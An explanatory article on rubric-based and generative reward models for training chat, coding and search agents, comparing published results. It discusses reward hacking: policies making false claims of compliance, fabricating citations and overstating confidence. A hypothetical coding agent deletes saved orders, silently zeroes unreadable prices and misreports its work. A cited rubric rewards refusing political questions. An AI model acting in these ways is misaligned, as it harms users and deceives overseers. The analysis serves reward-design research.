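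Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics includes a category for expectations that users hold but never state. Readiness in this sense fits that category well, since hardly anyone asks for "the email itself, not a description of it". If readiness instead means answering without needless clarifying questions, code could detect whether a response asks a question, but not whether the question was needed.

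*Kimi K2.5* calls for "strict" instruction following, which is hard to reconcile with partial credit. Under Jia and colleagues' template, an answer that gives one example when the user asked for three "partially follows" the instructions, so it gets 6 to 8 points out of 10. A strict check would fail it. A developer can combine the two by judging each instruction strictly and basing the grade on the share of instructions the answer follows. But if the landlord's contact form cuts off messages at 150 words, following the other instruction won't make up for exceeding that limit.

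### Kimi K2's published rubrics

The appendix to *Kimi K2* prints three core rubrics, which express the assistant's basic values, and two prescriptive rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking.

The first core rubric, on clarity and relevance, favors short answers that still cover everything the user wanted. Long lists count against an answer unless the request calls for them, and an answer should recommend only one option when the user expects a choice. If a user asks which of two laptops to buy, an answer that picks one and gives the main reason should score well, while one that describes both at length without choosing should score badly. Code can count the items in a list but can't determine whether the user needed them.

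The second covers conversational fluency and engagement. A good reply stays coherent, adapts its tone, offers relevant observations and asks follow-up questions judiciously. If the tenant mentions that the move followed a divorce, a brief kind word before the email would probably raise the mark, and a string of personal questions would lower it. A program that detects questions can't judge whether they are tactful.

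The third, on objective and grounded interaction, is about tone, despite its name. It lowers the mark for flattery and for comments on the request itself, such as how odd it is. A plain, respectful reply that addresses the task directly scores well. Checking replies against a list of stock compliments would catch some flattery but miss praise in unfamiliar words.

None of the three core rubrics mentions factual accuracy, so a critic that applied only these rubrics could prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one. K2's developers do list factuality among the aims of the self-critique reward, and they train a separate judge to find unsupported claims.

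The prescriptive rubrics are narrower. An answer must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good or how it fulfilled the request. Code could catch an opening like "Good question!", but it would also flag a wedding toast that the user wanted to open with praise. The ban on self-justification is harder to automate because an answer may still describe its own contents. It can say "This email has three short paragraphs" but not "The three short paragraphs make this email persuasive."

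Jia and colleagues' results show why a developer might want the second rule. Redundant explanation and self-praise made up about 22% of the text in responses from their policy trained with a scalar reward model, compared with between 4 and 5% for the policy trained with their GRM. In an example from another pair of policies, a user wanted a farewell card for their cat of 15 years. The policy trained with a scalar reward model wrote four cards and explained their design. The GRM-trained policy wrote only one card, but still followed it with a five-point explanation.

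K2's critic applies these rubrics along with others that the data team writes for particular kinds of request. The critic may weigh a rubric against its own "internal priors" unless the developers make that rubric mandatory. The published rubrics are therefore only part of the standard, and they don't settle whether the critic should prefer, for example, a brief answer with a small digression or a long one that stays on topic.

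### Confidence where caution is due

K2's developers acknowledge that their rubrics may favor confident, assertive answers even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. They attribute this to the preference for a single, direct answer and to the prescriptive rules, which prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong".

The second reason is puzzling because neither of the printed prescriptive rubrics prohibits hedging. The closest rule bans explaining why an answer is good, but "I might be wrong" casts doubt on the answer. Perhaps the developers used rules they didn't print, or the critic applied the ban to any self-assessment. Anyone who copies the printed rubrics may therefore get a weaker version of the side effect, though the preference for direct answers would remain.

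Suppose the tenant asks whether the landlord can legally keep the deposit, without saying where the apartment is. One rollout is "No, your landlord has to return it." Another is an explanation that this depends on local law and the lease, with a request for the location. The second answer is better, but the first is shorter and more decisive. If the critic usually scores answers like the first higher, the policy learns to give confident answers whether or not they are correct. Updating the critic on verifiable tasks helps little with this question because it has no answer key.

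The developers expect K2 to overstate certainty only occasionally, but give no measurements. They suggest that later rubrics could treat calibrated uncertainty (confidence that matches the chance of being right) in finer detail. A criterion could penalize disclaimers that fit any answer, such as "I'm only an AI and may be mistaken," and reward those that would change what the user does, such as "Deposit rules vary by state, so check yours before sending this." Without the text of K2.5's rubrics, outsiders can't tell whether the Kimi Team made such a change.

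### Checking whether an answer followed instructions

K2's developers use three checks when training it on complex instructions. Code checks instructions with verifiable results, such as length limits and some style rules. A judge model assesses constraints that require understanding. A third check looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

In the deposit email, code would count the words and the judge would decide whether "I'd hate for this to go any further" is a threat. The last check targets false claims an answer makes about itself, such as when it contains that line but ends, "I've kept the email free of any threats." A judge might believe the claim, and a policy in training could learn to make such claims more often. The prescriptive rubric against self-justification covers true claims as well. The developers don't report the checks' error rates or how they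 combine the results into a reward.

Both code and a judge are needed because they fail in different cases. In an example from Viswanathan and colleagues, a user wants "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish. Their code check gave full marks to both a correct translation and a jumble of Spanish words, random letters and Chinese characters. A judge model that gave one overall score also gave both answers full marks. When the same model used the checklist, it gave the translation 95.2 out of 100 and the jumble 0.

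Judge models need help checking exact requirements. On the part of RewardBench v2 that tests precise instruction following, the judge used by Weng and colleagues scored 61.8% when it gave one overall mark. It scored only 54.4% with rubric criteria alone, so splitting an evaluation into smaller questions doesn't make a model good at counting. Adding code checks to the overall mark raised the score to 66.4%, and combining the overall mark, rubric and code raised it to 71.0%.

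### Written criteria compared with one overall mark

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether giving the same judge a rubric produces a better policy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using 16 rollouts per prompt. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, both with access to reference answers. In the most successful version, GPT-4o-mini used the rubric to score each rollout from 1 to 10. In the baseline, it scored them without one.

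The rubrics raised the policy's score by up to 31% relative to the baseline on HealthBench, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also judged the HealthBench answers, using criteria written by physicians, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from the policy learning to write answers that this model scores highly. The GPQA gain is smaller but more trustworthy, because the questions have known answers.

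The researchers then trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark only | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Mark based on a model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Mark based on a rubric by human experts | 34.8% |
| Mark based on a model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

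Much of the improvement comes from the reference answer. A rubric written without a reference answer was not meaningfully better than an overall mark given with one. But most chat requests have no reference answer, so the relevant comparison for chat is between the first and third rows, where the rubric adds about eight points. The model's rubrics also did about as well as the experts', which is encouraging, although the test itself uses criteria written by physicians.

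A policy trained with rubrics limited to essential criteria scored 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for complete rubrics, which suggests that the less important criteria are also useful for training. Removing the labels for each criterion's importance raised the score to 38.8%, so the labels didn't seem to help.

In the main experiment, a fixed rubric with four generic criteria (accurate, complete, concise and useful in practice) did worse than rubrics written for each question. Those four criteria are close to the qualities on the Kimi Team's list, so a judge given only that list may not produce good rewards. Motwani and colleagues had more success with general criteria, but they used 13 and had the judge compare answers in pairs.

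Viswanathan and colleagues used 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. For each request, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct saw several answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. The same model then scored two of the policy's answers from 0 to 100 on each item, repeating this 25 times. The researchers averaged these scores, together with the result of a code check where one applied. This took about four days on eight GPUs.

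The researchers kept the 40% of answer pairs that differed most on at least one item and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. They also trained policies on the same requests with other ways of choosing the better answer:

| How the researchers chose the better answer | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
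| Same judge, one overall score | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Scalar reward model (Skywork) | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

InFoBench and FollowBench test models on requests with detailed constraints. Code is used to check the answers on IFEval, while language models do most or all of the grading on InFoBench, FollowBench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Scores on the last two include corrections for style and length.

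When the judge gave one overall score, training made the policy worse on four of the five benchmarks. With the checklist, the policy held steady on IFEval and improved on the other four. This is good evidence for spelling out the criteria, because both runs used the same judge model and sampled each score 25 times. The code checks explain only part of the difference, since the checklist policy still scored 73.8% on FollowBench without them.

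The IFEval result is less impressive than the abstract suggests. The checklist policy gained only 0.1 points on the strict version of the test, which the table reports. Its score rose from 75.0% to 77.3% on a looser version that makes small corrections to an answer before checking it.

### Written criteria compared with scalar reward models

The checklist study's title overstates its results for general chat. Training with the Skywork reward model produced a better policy than training with the checklist on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, although the checklist did better on the three benchmarks with explicit constraints.

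Weng and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026, using online reinforcement learning and a newer Skywork model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with several rewards, keeping the prompts and training budget the same. Code judged IFEval, and a language model judged WritingBench, which covers many kinds of writing:

| Training reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.1 | 50.4 |
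| Scalar reward model (Skywork) | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall mark | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall mark and code checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The scalar reward model improved writing almost as much as the full combination but helped less with exact instructions. It didn't raise the policy's score on IFEval. It raised the score on IFBench, another test of precise instruction following, from 13.4 to 17.9, compared with 21.3 for the full combination. This is probably because such models learn from people's overall preferences, and people may barely penalize a missed word limit if the answer reads well. The rubric improved writing more than the overall mark did, and the code checks brought the largest further gain on IFEval.

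The full reward also improved three other policies. One of them, GLM-4.7-Flash, rose from 28.3 to 47.8 on Arena-Hard v2.0, where a language model judges the answers. Weng and colleagues also asked three people without special training to compare answers, but consider this comparison too small to be more than a sanity check.

Human readers play a larger part in *Writing-Zero*, which trained policies to write in Chinese. Its GRM writes criteria for the request, compares two answers and gives each a score from 0 to 10. As in OpenRS, the reference is a random rollout from the same group. A rollout gets a reward of 1 if it scores higher than the reference and −1 if it doesn't. Because this reward is binary even though the scores are graded, an answer that wins by half a point counts as much as one that wins by five.

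Human evaluators compared answers to 166 requests. They preferred the GRM-trained policy to its starting point 47 times, preferred the starting point 13 times, and called the rest ties. They preferred the GRM-trained policy to one trained with a scalar reward model 28 times and the reverse 18 times, with 120 ties, a difference that could easily be chance. On the researchers' own reward model, which was trained on preferences for their test requests, the GRM-trained policy scored 3.93 and the scalar-trained policy 3.69. On WritingBench, the GRM-trained policy scored slightly lower, 8.68 to 8.77. The two policies were also trained with different algorithms, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the GRM.

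WritingBench scores may not be reliable here. When Jia and colleagues used the scalar reward to train a model that had no prior fine-tuning, its answers became largely unreadable, yet it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, higher than any other policy they tested. This is also a reason to be cautious about the WritingBench scores of Weng and colleagues' policies, although their IFEval scores don't have this problem.

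### Whose preferences the criteria express

K2.5's developers say its GRMs grade answers by "Kimi's internal value criteria", which they consider critical to the user experience. The company chooses these criteria. K2's rubrics show how much such criteria can depend on taste. Many people like a short reply with a single recommendation, but others may reasonably prefer a long list of all the options.

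Some criteria reflect politics or law as well as taste. In *Writing-Zero*, a paper from the Chinese company Alibaba, the template's definition of harmlessness includes refusing to answer politically sensitive questions. If an answer scores low on harmlessness, the judge must give that criterion more weight. A refusal would earn a higher mark under this criterion than a balanced essay on a sensitive political subject, though a user who wanted the essay may find the refusal useless.

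When a language model writes the rubrics, the criteria still depend on what that model treats as a good answer, so the choice of model affects which answers win. Weng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with an open model as the rubric writer, keeping the requests and the judge the same. With rubrics alone, accuracy on RewardBench v2 fell from 77.0% to 75.0%. On the part that tests whether a judge treats equally good answers alike, it fell from 91.8% to 80.9%.

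Publishing the criteria lets other people find problems in them, though it doesn't make them neutral. Anyone can read K2's core rubrics and notice that they omit accuracy, or find the rule about political questions in the *Writing-Zero* template. Gunjal and colleagues released their rubrics for about 40,000 questions, so outsiders can discover the "immulcifiers". For K2.5, readers have only the names of the qualities. They can't check whether "appropriate level of detail" means the same brevity that K2's critic favored, or what the GRM does when helpfulness conflicts with another value. But publishing criteria used in training also makes it easier for others to write answers that exploit them.

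A reward based on many people's choices can also train a policy to ignore minority preferences. If, for a certain kind of question, 60% of users prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a long one, a policy that maximizes the average preference will always give the short one. K2 ranked fifth on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 blind votes, which suggests that its style appealed to many voters. The ranking doesn't show how many of them would have preferred a different style.

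In the rubric systems described here, a user's preferences count mainly when they appear in the conversation. If someone writes "give me every option", the judge can mark an answer down for ignoring that instruction. K2's clarity rubric likewise allows long lists when the request requires them. A developer could cover unstated preferences by adding a line to the rubric such as "this user usually wants sources and a full explanation", which would be much easier than retraining a scalar reward model for each person. But the system would need a way to learn those preferences, and users might not want it to keep a record of them.

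## Grading coding and search agents

A chat answer such as the deposit email is short enough for a GRM to read in full. An agent may run dozens of searches or edit ten files before it finishes, and its actions along the way can matter as much as what it delivers. *Kimi K2.5* describes using GRMs across "agentic behaviors and multimodal trajectories", which suggests that its evaluators assess the steps as well as the result. The paper doesn't explain how a GRM handles such long records, but other teams have published their methods.

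### What the evaluator has to work with

An evaluator that receives only the final result takes little compute to run, but it can't tell whether an agent did the research or made up its findings. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe models that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and journalistic research. All the models they used to collect trajectories sometimes answered a research question without calling a single search tool. A typical report of this kind cited seven made-up web addresses. Such a report looks well sourced to an evaluator that reads only the text, but a program that counts tool calls or a GRM that opens the links would catch it.

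Giving the evaluator the full trajectory is a problem because trajectories can be long. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (unrelated to Kimi K2), puts the average search trajectory late in training at about 62,000 tokens, roughly 84% of which were tool output.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, measured what happens when a long record doesn't fit. Their reward model reads a coding agent's whole trajectory and scores it. They used it to choose the best of 32 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests:

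| Longest input the reward model accepts | Trajectories it could score | Tasks solved by the chosen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

A single attempt by the same policy solved 67.0% of tasks, so the reward model with the shortest input did no better than choosing an attempt at random.

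The alternative is to shorten the record. When a trajectory approaches the policy's limit, the Thomson system replaces old tool outputs with placeholders that name the original calls and keeps the latest two turns word for word. The policy then summarizes the earlier work. This lets the agent continue, but a mistake in a summary can carry through to the final report. One source was an English court document on "McKenzie friends", lay people who help people who have no lawyer in court. It said judges may sometimes let them address the court. One summary changed this to "exceptional circumstances" and added a case citation that wasn't in the document. A judge model gave that summary 0.71 for factuality and a more faithful one 0.94. Chen and colleagues therefore reward good summaries separately from good reports.

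Some criteria can't be checked from text. A spreadsheet copied into a prompt may show the number 1,240 but not whether the cell contains a formula or a typed-in value. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) sorted 2,464 criteria for financial tasks by what it takes to verify them. One category requires the verifier to recompute a figure from its inputs. Because similar criteria can require different files, the paper recommends that the verifier decide which files to open as it works.

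Several teams already use models to grade agents' work. In *K2-Horizon*, the judge for office tasks inspects the submitted files and gives a graded reward, with no binary check. For tasks that change a database, code checks the final state and a model grades the rest. In *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), an evaluator agent inspects a large codebase over several rounds and compares it with the specification. The team used this agent to select training data, which worked better than a random selection of the same size.

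### One score for hundreds of actions

The usual algorithms reduce an evaluator's assessment of a trajectory to one advantage and apply it to every token the policy wrote, however careful the assessment is. If a coding agent misreads an error message, spends 40 tool calls on the wrong file, then finds the bug and passes the tests, training reinforces the 40 wasted calls as much as the fix. Penalties for similar detours in failed attempts will partly cancel this out, but only over many rollouts.

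*K2-Horizon* makes two adjustments that reduce the problem but don't identify which actions were good. It doesn't train on the tokens that tools returned, since the policy didn't choose them, and it weights each trajectory equally regardless of length.

A more direct approach compares continuations from the same point. Chen and colleagues record research runs and cut them off at important decisions. The policy continues each run several times from the cut, and a judge or program scores the continuations. Because everything before the cut is identical, differences in quality must come from what follows it. A typical run contains one or two planning calls, about 17 research calls, many summaries and one final report, and each kind of decision gets its own reward.

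A second stage trains on complete runs, with one advantage per run, so that the policy also learns to combine these skills. For this stage, Chen and colleagues merged the system's planner, researcher, summarizer and report writer into one agent. When they put the trained policy back into the original multi-agent system, five of six measures of report quality improved, with the largest gains in factuality and completeness. This suggests that the skills transferred, but the problem of every step in a complete run sharing the same credit remains unsolved.

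Comparing continuations of a coding agent's run requires criteria about the agent's decisions. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) predicts a coding agent's final reward before the agent finishes. It has a model write rubrics for continuations from a shared starting point. The model's instructions prohibit vague criteria such as "thoroughness" unless the rubric defines concrete evidence for them, and discourage rewarding a behavior just because most continuations share it. A good criterion might be whether the agent reproduced the bug before editing the code.

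In *Kimi K2.5*, a main agent can delegate work to subagents, which makes credit even harder to assign. Whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show which subagents did well. The Kimi Team avoids the problem by freezing the subagents and training only the main agent.

### What unit tests establish

The standard reward for code is whether a patch, a set of changes to the code, passes the project's tests. The Qwen Team builds training tasks from changes that real projects have accepted. A program separates each change into the fix and the accompanying tests, then confirms that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. A pass is therefore good evidence that a patch produces the behavior those tests check.

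Passing the tests doesn't establish that a patch does what the user wanted, because the original developers may have discussed requirements that appear in neither the task description nor the tests. Tests can also reject correct patches. In the Qwen Team's data, some tests check a feature unrelated to the task, and others require output that reproduces a typo in the original fix. The team had a judge model explore each repository and filter out tasks that were unclear or had mismatched tests. Training on the remaining tasks produced better results on two of three software benchmarks and similar results on the third. The judge only selected the tasks, so no graded reward replaced or supplemented the binary one.

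Counting passed tests gives a finer reward, but the earlier experiment by Li and colleagues showed that the count can favor the wrong program. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *CodeLift* that many of a project's tests cover features that already worked. If 98 of 100 tests passed before the agent started, a patch that does nothing earns 0.98. CodeLift groups tests that reject the same patches, so 50 near-copies of an easy test count as one, and gives more weight to groups that few patches pass. The resulting grade replaces the all-or-nothing reward, but it can't capture qualities that nobody wrote a test for, because it still comes entirely from tests.

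### Two patches that pass the same tests

Suppose an online shop's software crashes when a price contains a comma, as in "1,200", and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The tests check that "1,200" becomes 1200 and that prices without commas still work.

Patch A changes two lines and removes the comma with a function the project already has. The agent tells the developer that European-style prices, such as "1.200,50", still cause an error.

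Patch B replaces the two lines with 80 lines of new code and reformats four unrelated files. It turns any price it can't read into 0, so the software no longer crashes but may give products away. While working, the agent also deletes a folder of saved orders that it mistook for temporary files. It reports that all price formats now work.

Both patches pass every test. A GRM with a simple rubric could grade them like this:

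| Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats prices outside the tests sensibly | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Changes only what the task needs | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Is readable and fits the codebase | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Takes no unrequested actions | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports accurately to the user | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted grade** | | **0.85** | **0.10** |
| **Test result** | | **1** | **1** |

If tests were the only reward, training would reinforce both patches equally. A GRM's grade also depends on whether it reads the whole trajectory or only the patch. If the saved orders aren't under version control, their deletion appears in the trajectory but not in the patch. A GRM that reads only the patch would then give B full marks for avoiding unrequested actions, and B's grade would rise to 0.30.

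The weights are a matter of judgment. *Orchard* (2026), which describes an open framework for training agents, gives 0.15 of the total weight to whether a patch is small, addresses the root cause and stays within files the agent read. The other 0.85 covers how well the agent tested its own work, including whether its tests would catch a wrong patch and whether it acted on failures. Patch B could lose at most 0.15 for its sprawling edits. The judge's marks rose during reinforcement learning, but this is weak evidence of better code because the marks were part of the reward.

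Criteria for code also have to fit the repository. A GRM can't judge whether a patch reuses the right function without information that the function exists. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) have an agent explore the repository and write a checklist, which a judge then uses to score patches without running them. When this method chose among several attempts by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the chosen patches solved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified, at least 3.5 percentage points more than with the other selection methods they compared. The rubrics were used to select finished patches, not to train a model.

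*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) builds on this method. Its rubric writer may only include criteria that any correct implementation can satisfy, so an unusual but valid fix doesn't lose marks. The score estimates what share of the task's requirements a patch meets, weighted by importance. A patch that meets four of five equally important requirements should score 0.8 and fail the tests, so the score and the tests can disagree even when both are right. Other disagreements occur because the tests are faulty, the rubric contains the wrong criteria, or the judge marks a good criterion incorrectly.

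### Training coding agents with graded scores

SWE-RM provides the best evidence on whether a graded score helps in training. The model reads a trajectory and answers YES or NO on whether the agent solved the task. Its score is the relative probability of YES, as in the yes/no method described earlier. The model is similar to a GRM but not a full one, because it doesn't write a critique.

SWE-RM's training labels come from tests, so it learns to estimate how likely a patch is to pass them, not how readable or restrained the patch is. It could easily give Patches A and B similar scores.

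Shum and colleagues found that a reward model's ability to choose the best attempt is a poor guide to its usefulness in training. When used to choose among attempts, two of their early reward models improved results by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. One supported steady reinforcement learning, but the other made training collapse. Choosing the best attempt only requires a good attempt to get the highest score, whereas reinforcement learning uses every score in the group. The model that worked was better at separating successful attempts from unsuccessful ones. It was also about three times better calibrated, meaning its scores matched actual success rates more closely. If a model gives 0.9 to attempts that succeed only 60% of the time, the policy learns from inflated rewards.

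Good calibration took a lot of data. A reward model trained on 500 trajectories had about seven times the calibration error of one trained on 100,000. Models trained on fewer than 5,000 sometimes did worse as the number of attempts grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad trajectory with a mistakenly high score.

In the main experiment, Shum and colleagues trained a policy based on Qwen3-30B-A3B with different rewards. On SWE-bench Verified, adding SWE-RM's score to the test result gave 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The table shows four other benchmarks:

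| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| SWE-RM replaces tests | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| SWE-RM added to tests | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is 15 more solved tasks, and each task was attempted only once, so chance could explain some of it. But training with the combined reward also gave the best results on all four other benchmarks, so the improvement is probably real. Training with SWE-RM alone brought faster progress at first but then fell behind the combined reward, probably because no test results corrected SWE-RM's mistakes. The combined reward adds at least a full point for passing the tests, so a failed patch cannot outscore a successful one.

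These results support adding a graded score to tests, but for a narrower reason than the shop example suggests. The benchmarks measure only whether a patch passes, which is also all that SWE-RM predicts. The graded score probably helps by distinguishing near misses from hopeless attempts and by correcting the results of some unreliable tests. This experiment can't show whether a GRM that grades readability or restraint produces agents that developers prefer.

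### Searches with a known answer

When a search question has a short, known answer, such as the year a bridge opened, the evaluator only needs to compare the agent's answer with the correct one, much as a unit test checks a program's output. *K2-Horizon* uses a language model for this comparison, since "1937" and "It opened in 1937" should both count. The model gives a binary verdict, with no graded quality score. During training, the search agent's average reward rose from 55.4% to 61.8%, with nearly all of the gain in the first 20 steps.

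Checking only whether the final answer matches doesn't show where a failed search went wrong. *CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps this binary check but adds a critic that helps during the search. The agent can ask for feedback at any point. The same language model then acts as the critic, reading the trajectory so far and giving written advice on what to try next, without a grade.

The agent has to learn when asking is worthwhile. For each question, Liu and colleagues compare the success rate of rollouts that asked for feedback with that of rollouts that didn't:

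$$\hat u = \bar r_{\text{asked}} - \bar r_{\text{did not ask}}$$

If three of four rollouts with feedback succeed but only one of four without it does, the gap in success rate is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Rollouts that asked for feedback then receive a bonus proportional to this gap, or a penalty if asking seemed to hurt. Repeated requests also reduce the reward.

Liu and colleagues also divide credit within a successful rollout. When feedback seems to have helped, they lower the advantage of tokens before the agent's first request for feedback and raise it for tokens after the feedback. For example, an advantage of 0.8 might become 0.6 before the request and 1.0 after the feedback. This makes sense if the agent usually asks after it has gone off course, as it does in the demonstrations from which it first learned to ask. But an agent that did good work before asking would get too little credit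 for that work.

The critic learns from pairs of trajectories that share a question and have similar histories. In each pair, one trajectory succeeded after feedback and the other failed, and training favors the advice from the successful one. The researchers collect new pairs as the agent improves, so the critic's advice can adapt as the agent's mistakes change. Early feedback was often about misread results, while later feedback was more often about repeated queries and faulty logic.

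Ordinary GRPO averaged 49.7% exact matches on seven question-answering benchmarks, and CAFE averaged 52.5%. The new ways of assigning credit raised the score to 51.9% without separate critic training, which added only the remaining 0.6 points. CAFE also reduced the share of answers with an unsupported claim from 17.6% to 12.6%, even though the binary reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

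### Rubrics that change during training

A report on treatments for a rare disease should cover the main options, support its claims, stay on topic and give a suitable amount of detail. Two good reports may share hardly a sentence, so there is no single answer to match them against. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on such tasks, replacing answer matching with a graded reward based on rubrics that change during training.

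Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and a language model uses the results to write an initial rubric that stays in place throughout training. The results can supply facts that the model might not know. During training, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's reports for a question, along with their search records, and writes additional criteria. Some reward a strength or a relevant fact found in only some of the reports. Others penalize a bad habit, such as copying source passages word for word to make citations look accurate.

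A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then removes added criteria on which all reports got the same mark and, of the rest, keeps a limited number with the widest spread. For example, a criterion that checks whether a report mentions a drug's side effects has a standard deviation of 0 if all eight reports mention them, so it can't separate the reports. If only four do, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the criterion ranks near the top. Motwani and colleagues' growing rubric adds criteria on a fixed schedule, whereas DR Tulu adds them in response to what the policy writes.

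Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four report-writing benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The strongest earlier open model, Tongyi DeepResearch, scored 50.0, and OpenAI's research agent scored 64.9. Earlier open models didn't produce citations, which lowered their scores on one benchmark, and the researchers tested some commercial systems on only 100 questions for certain benchmarks. The gain during reinforcement learning is more informative than these comparisons, though separate rewards for format, searching and citations also contributed to it. All four benchmarks use rubrics, so they measure much the same skills that the training rewarded.

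A wide spread is also an imperfect sign of a useful criterion. If the judge can't decide whether a report is "insightful", its marks will vary almost at random and the criterion may stay in the rubric. Chen and colleagues offer a way to detect this. They score the same responses repeatedly and compare the spread between responses, $\sigma_{\text{comp}}$, with the judge's own variation, $\sigma_{\text{judge}}$:

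$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{comp}}}{\sigma_{\text{judge}}}$$

If the spread is 0.06 between responses and 0.12 between repeated scores of the same response, the ratio is 0.5, and only a fifth of the variance in a single round of scores reflects differences between the responses. Chen and colleagues found that this ratio helped predict whether a reward would improve during training. They use it to reject noisy judges, then compare the remaining judges with human experts' preferences, because a judge can be consistent but wrong.

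### Checking claims and citations

The Thomson system uses separate rewards for different aspects of a report's quality. For completeness, a judge checks the report against a human expert's rubric that distinguishes required points from helpful ones. Relevance depends on whether each claim bears on the question. To discourage padding, another reward depends on whether removing a sentence would change the advice.

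Factuality requires the evaluator to open the sources. A model first splits the report into small, self-contained claims. The system then retrieves the documents cited in the same paragraph, and a judge decides whether they support each claim:

| Verdict on the claim | Value |
|---|---|
| Supported | 1 |
| Partly supported | 0.5 |
| No supporting citation | 0.1 |
| Citation is irrelevant | 0.05 |
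| Citation contradicts it | 0 |

The reward is the average score across all claims. A report with six supported claims and one of each of the other four kinds scores 6.65/10, or about 0.67. A claim with an irrelevant citation or no supporting citation can still earn full credit if it follows from claims the judge has already verified. Without this rule, a reasonable conclusion would lose marks because no source states it directly.

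Under these values, a claim that its own source contradicts scores only 0.1 less than a claim without a citation, which is questionable because a lawyer who relied on the contradicted claim could be in serious trouble. Contradicted claims remained about as common during training of the smaller Thomson model, while the share of supported claims rose from 47% to 65% and the share without a supporting citation fell from 13% to about 1%. Attaching a source was evidently easier to learn than reading it correctly. The completeness reward also barely changed, so most of the visible progress was in support and clarity.

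Code handles the parts of citation quality that don't require interpretation. It checks that each cited authority exists in a database, that the written citation and its link lead to the same document, and that the format is correct. It also rewards a variety of sources. If a report cites source $i$ a total of $n_i$ times and has $U$ different sources, the diversity score is

$$D = \frac{U}{\sum_{i=1}^{U} \sqrt{n_i}}$$

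A report that cites one source four times scores 1/2, while a report that cites four sources once each scores 1. This discourages an agent from repeating a safe citation, but it also penalizes a report that relies on one statute for good reason.

This system adds graded judgments to code checks, which can themselves give partial credit. It has no binary answer check for the judgments to replace. The larger Thomson model scored higher than the base model on legal research (88.9 versus 87.3), tax research (82.4 versus 78.7) and journalistic research (80.9 versus 77.2). Training on new documents and preference pairs came before reinforcement learning, so these gains can't all be attributed to the rewards.

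A reward model can also learn to check directly whether retrieved text supports an answer. RAGferee (2025) turns question-answering datasets into preference pairs in which the better answer is the one the text supports, even if the other is more polished. This is meant to correct reward models trained on ordinary chat preferences, which may score a fluent answer above a plainer one that stays within the evidence. RAGferee trains the evaluator but doesn't specify whether to add its score to a binary check or use it alone.

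### Grading the safety of an agent's actions

The harm in the shop example came from the agent deleting the folder, not from anything it wrote. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to train agents against such behavior. GPT-5.1 writes criteria for each task in four areas: which tools the agent uses, what inputs it gives them, whether its final response is safe, and whether it helps the user. Each criterion is either met or not, and a weighted average of the results gives a grade between −1 and 1.

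In RUBAS, code checks every kind of criterion except whether the agent refused, which requires a judge model. RUBAS isn't a typical GRM because a model writes the rubric but code does most of the grading. Its graded reward replaces two binary alternatives. One rewards fixed behavior for each type of task, such as refusing a harmful request without using any tools. The other uses a safety model's verdict on the whole rollout.

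| Training | Qwen3-8B: average risk | Qwen3-8B: tool-use score | Qwen3-14B: average risk | Qwen3-14B: tool-use score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 83.7 | 54.8% | 85.3 |
| Binary rules | 24.2% | 80.8 | 26.4% | 81.2 |
| Binary safety model | 26.0% | 79.2 | 27.7% | 82.3 |
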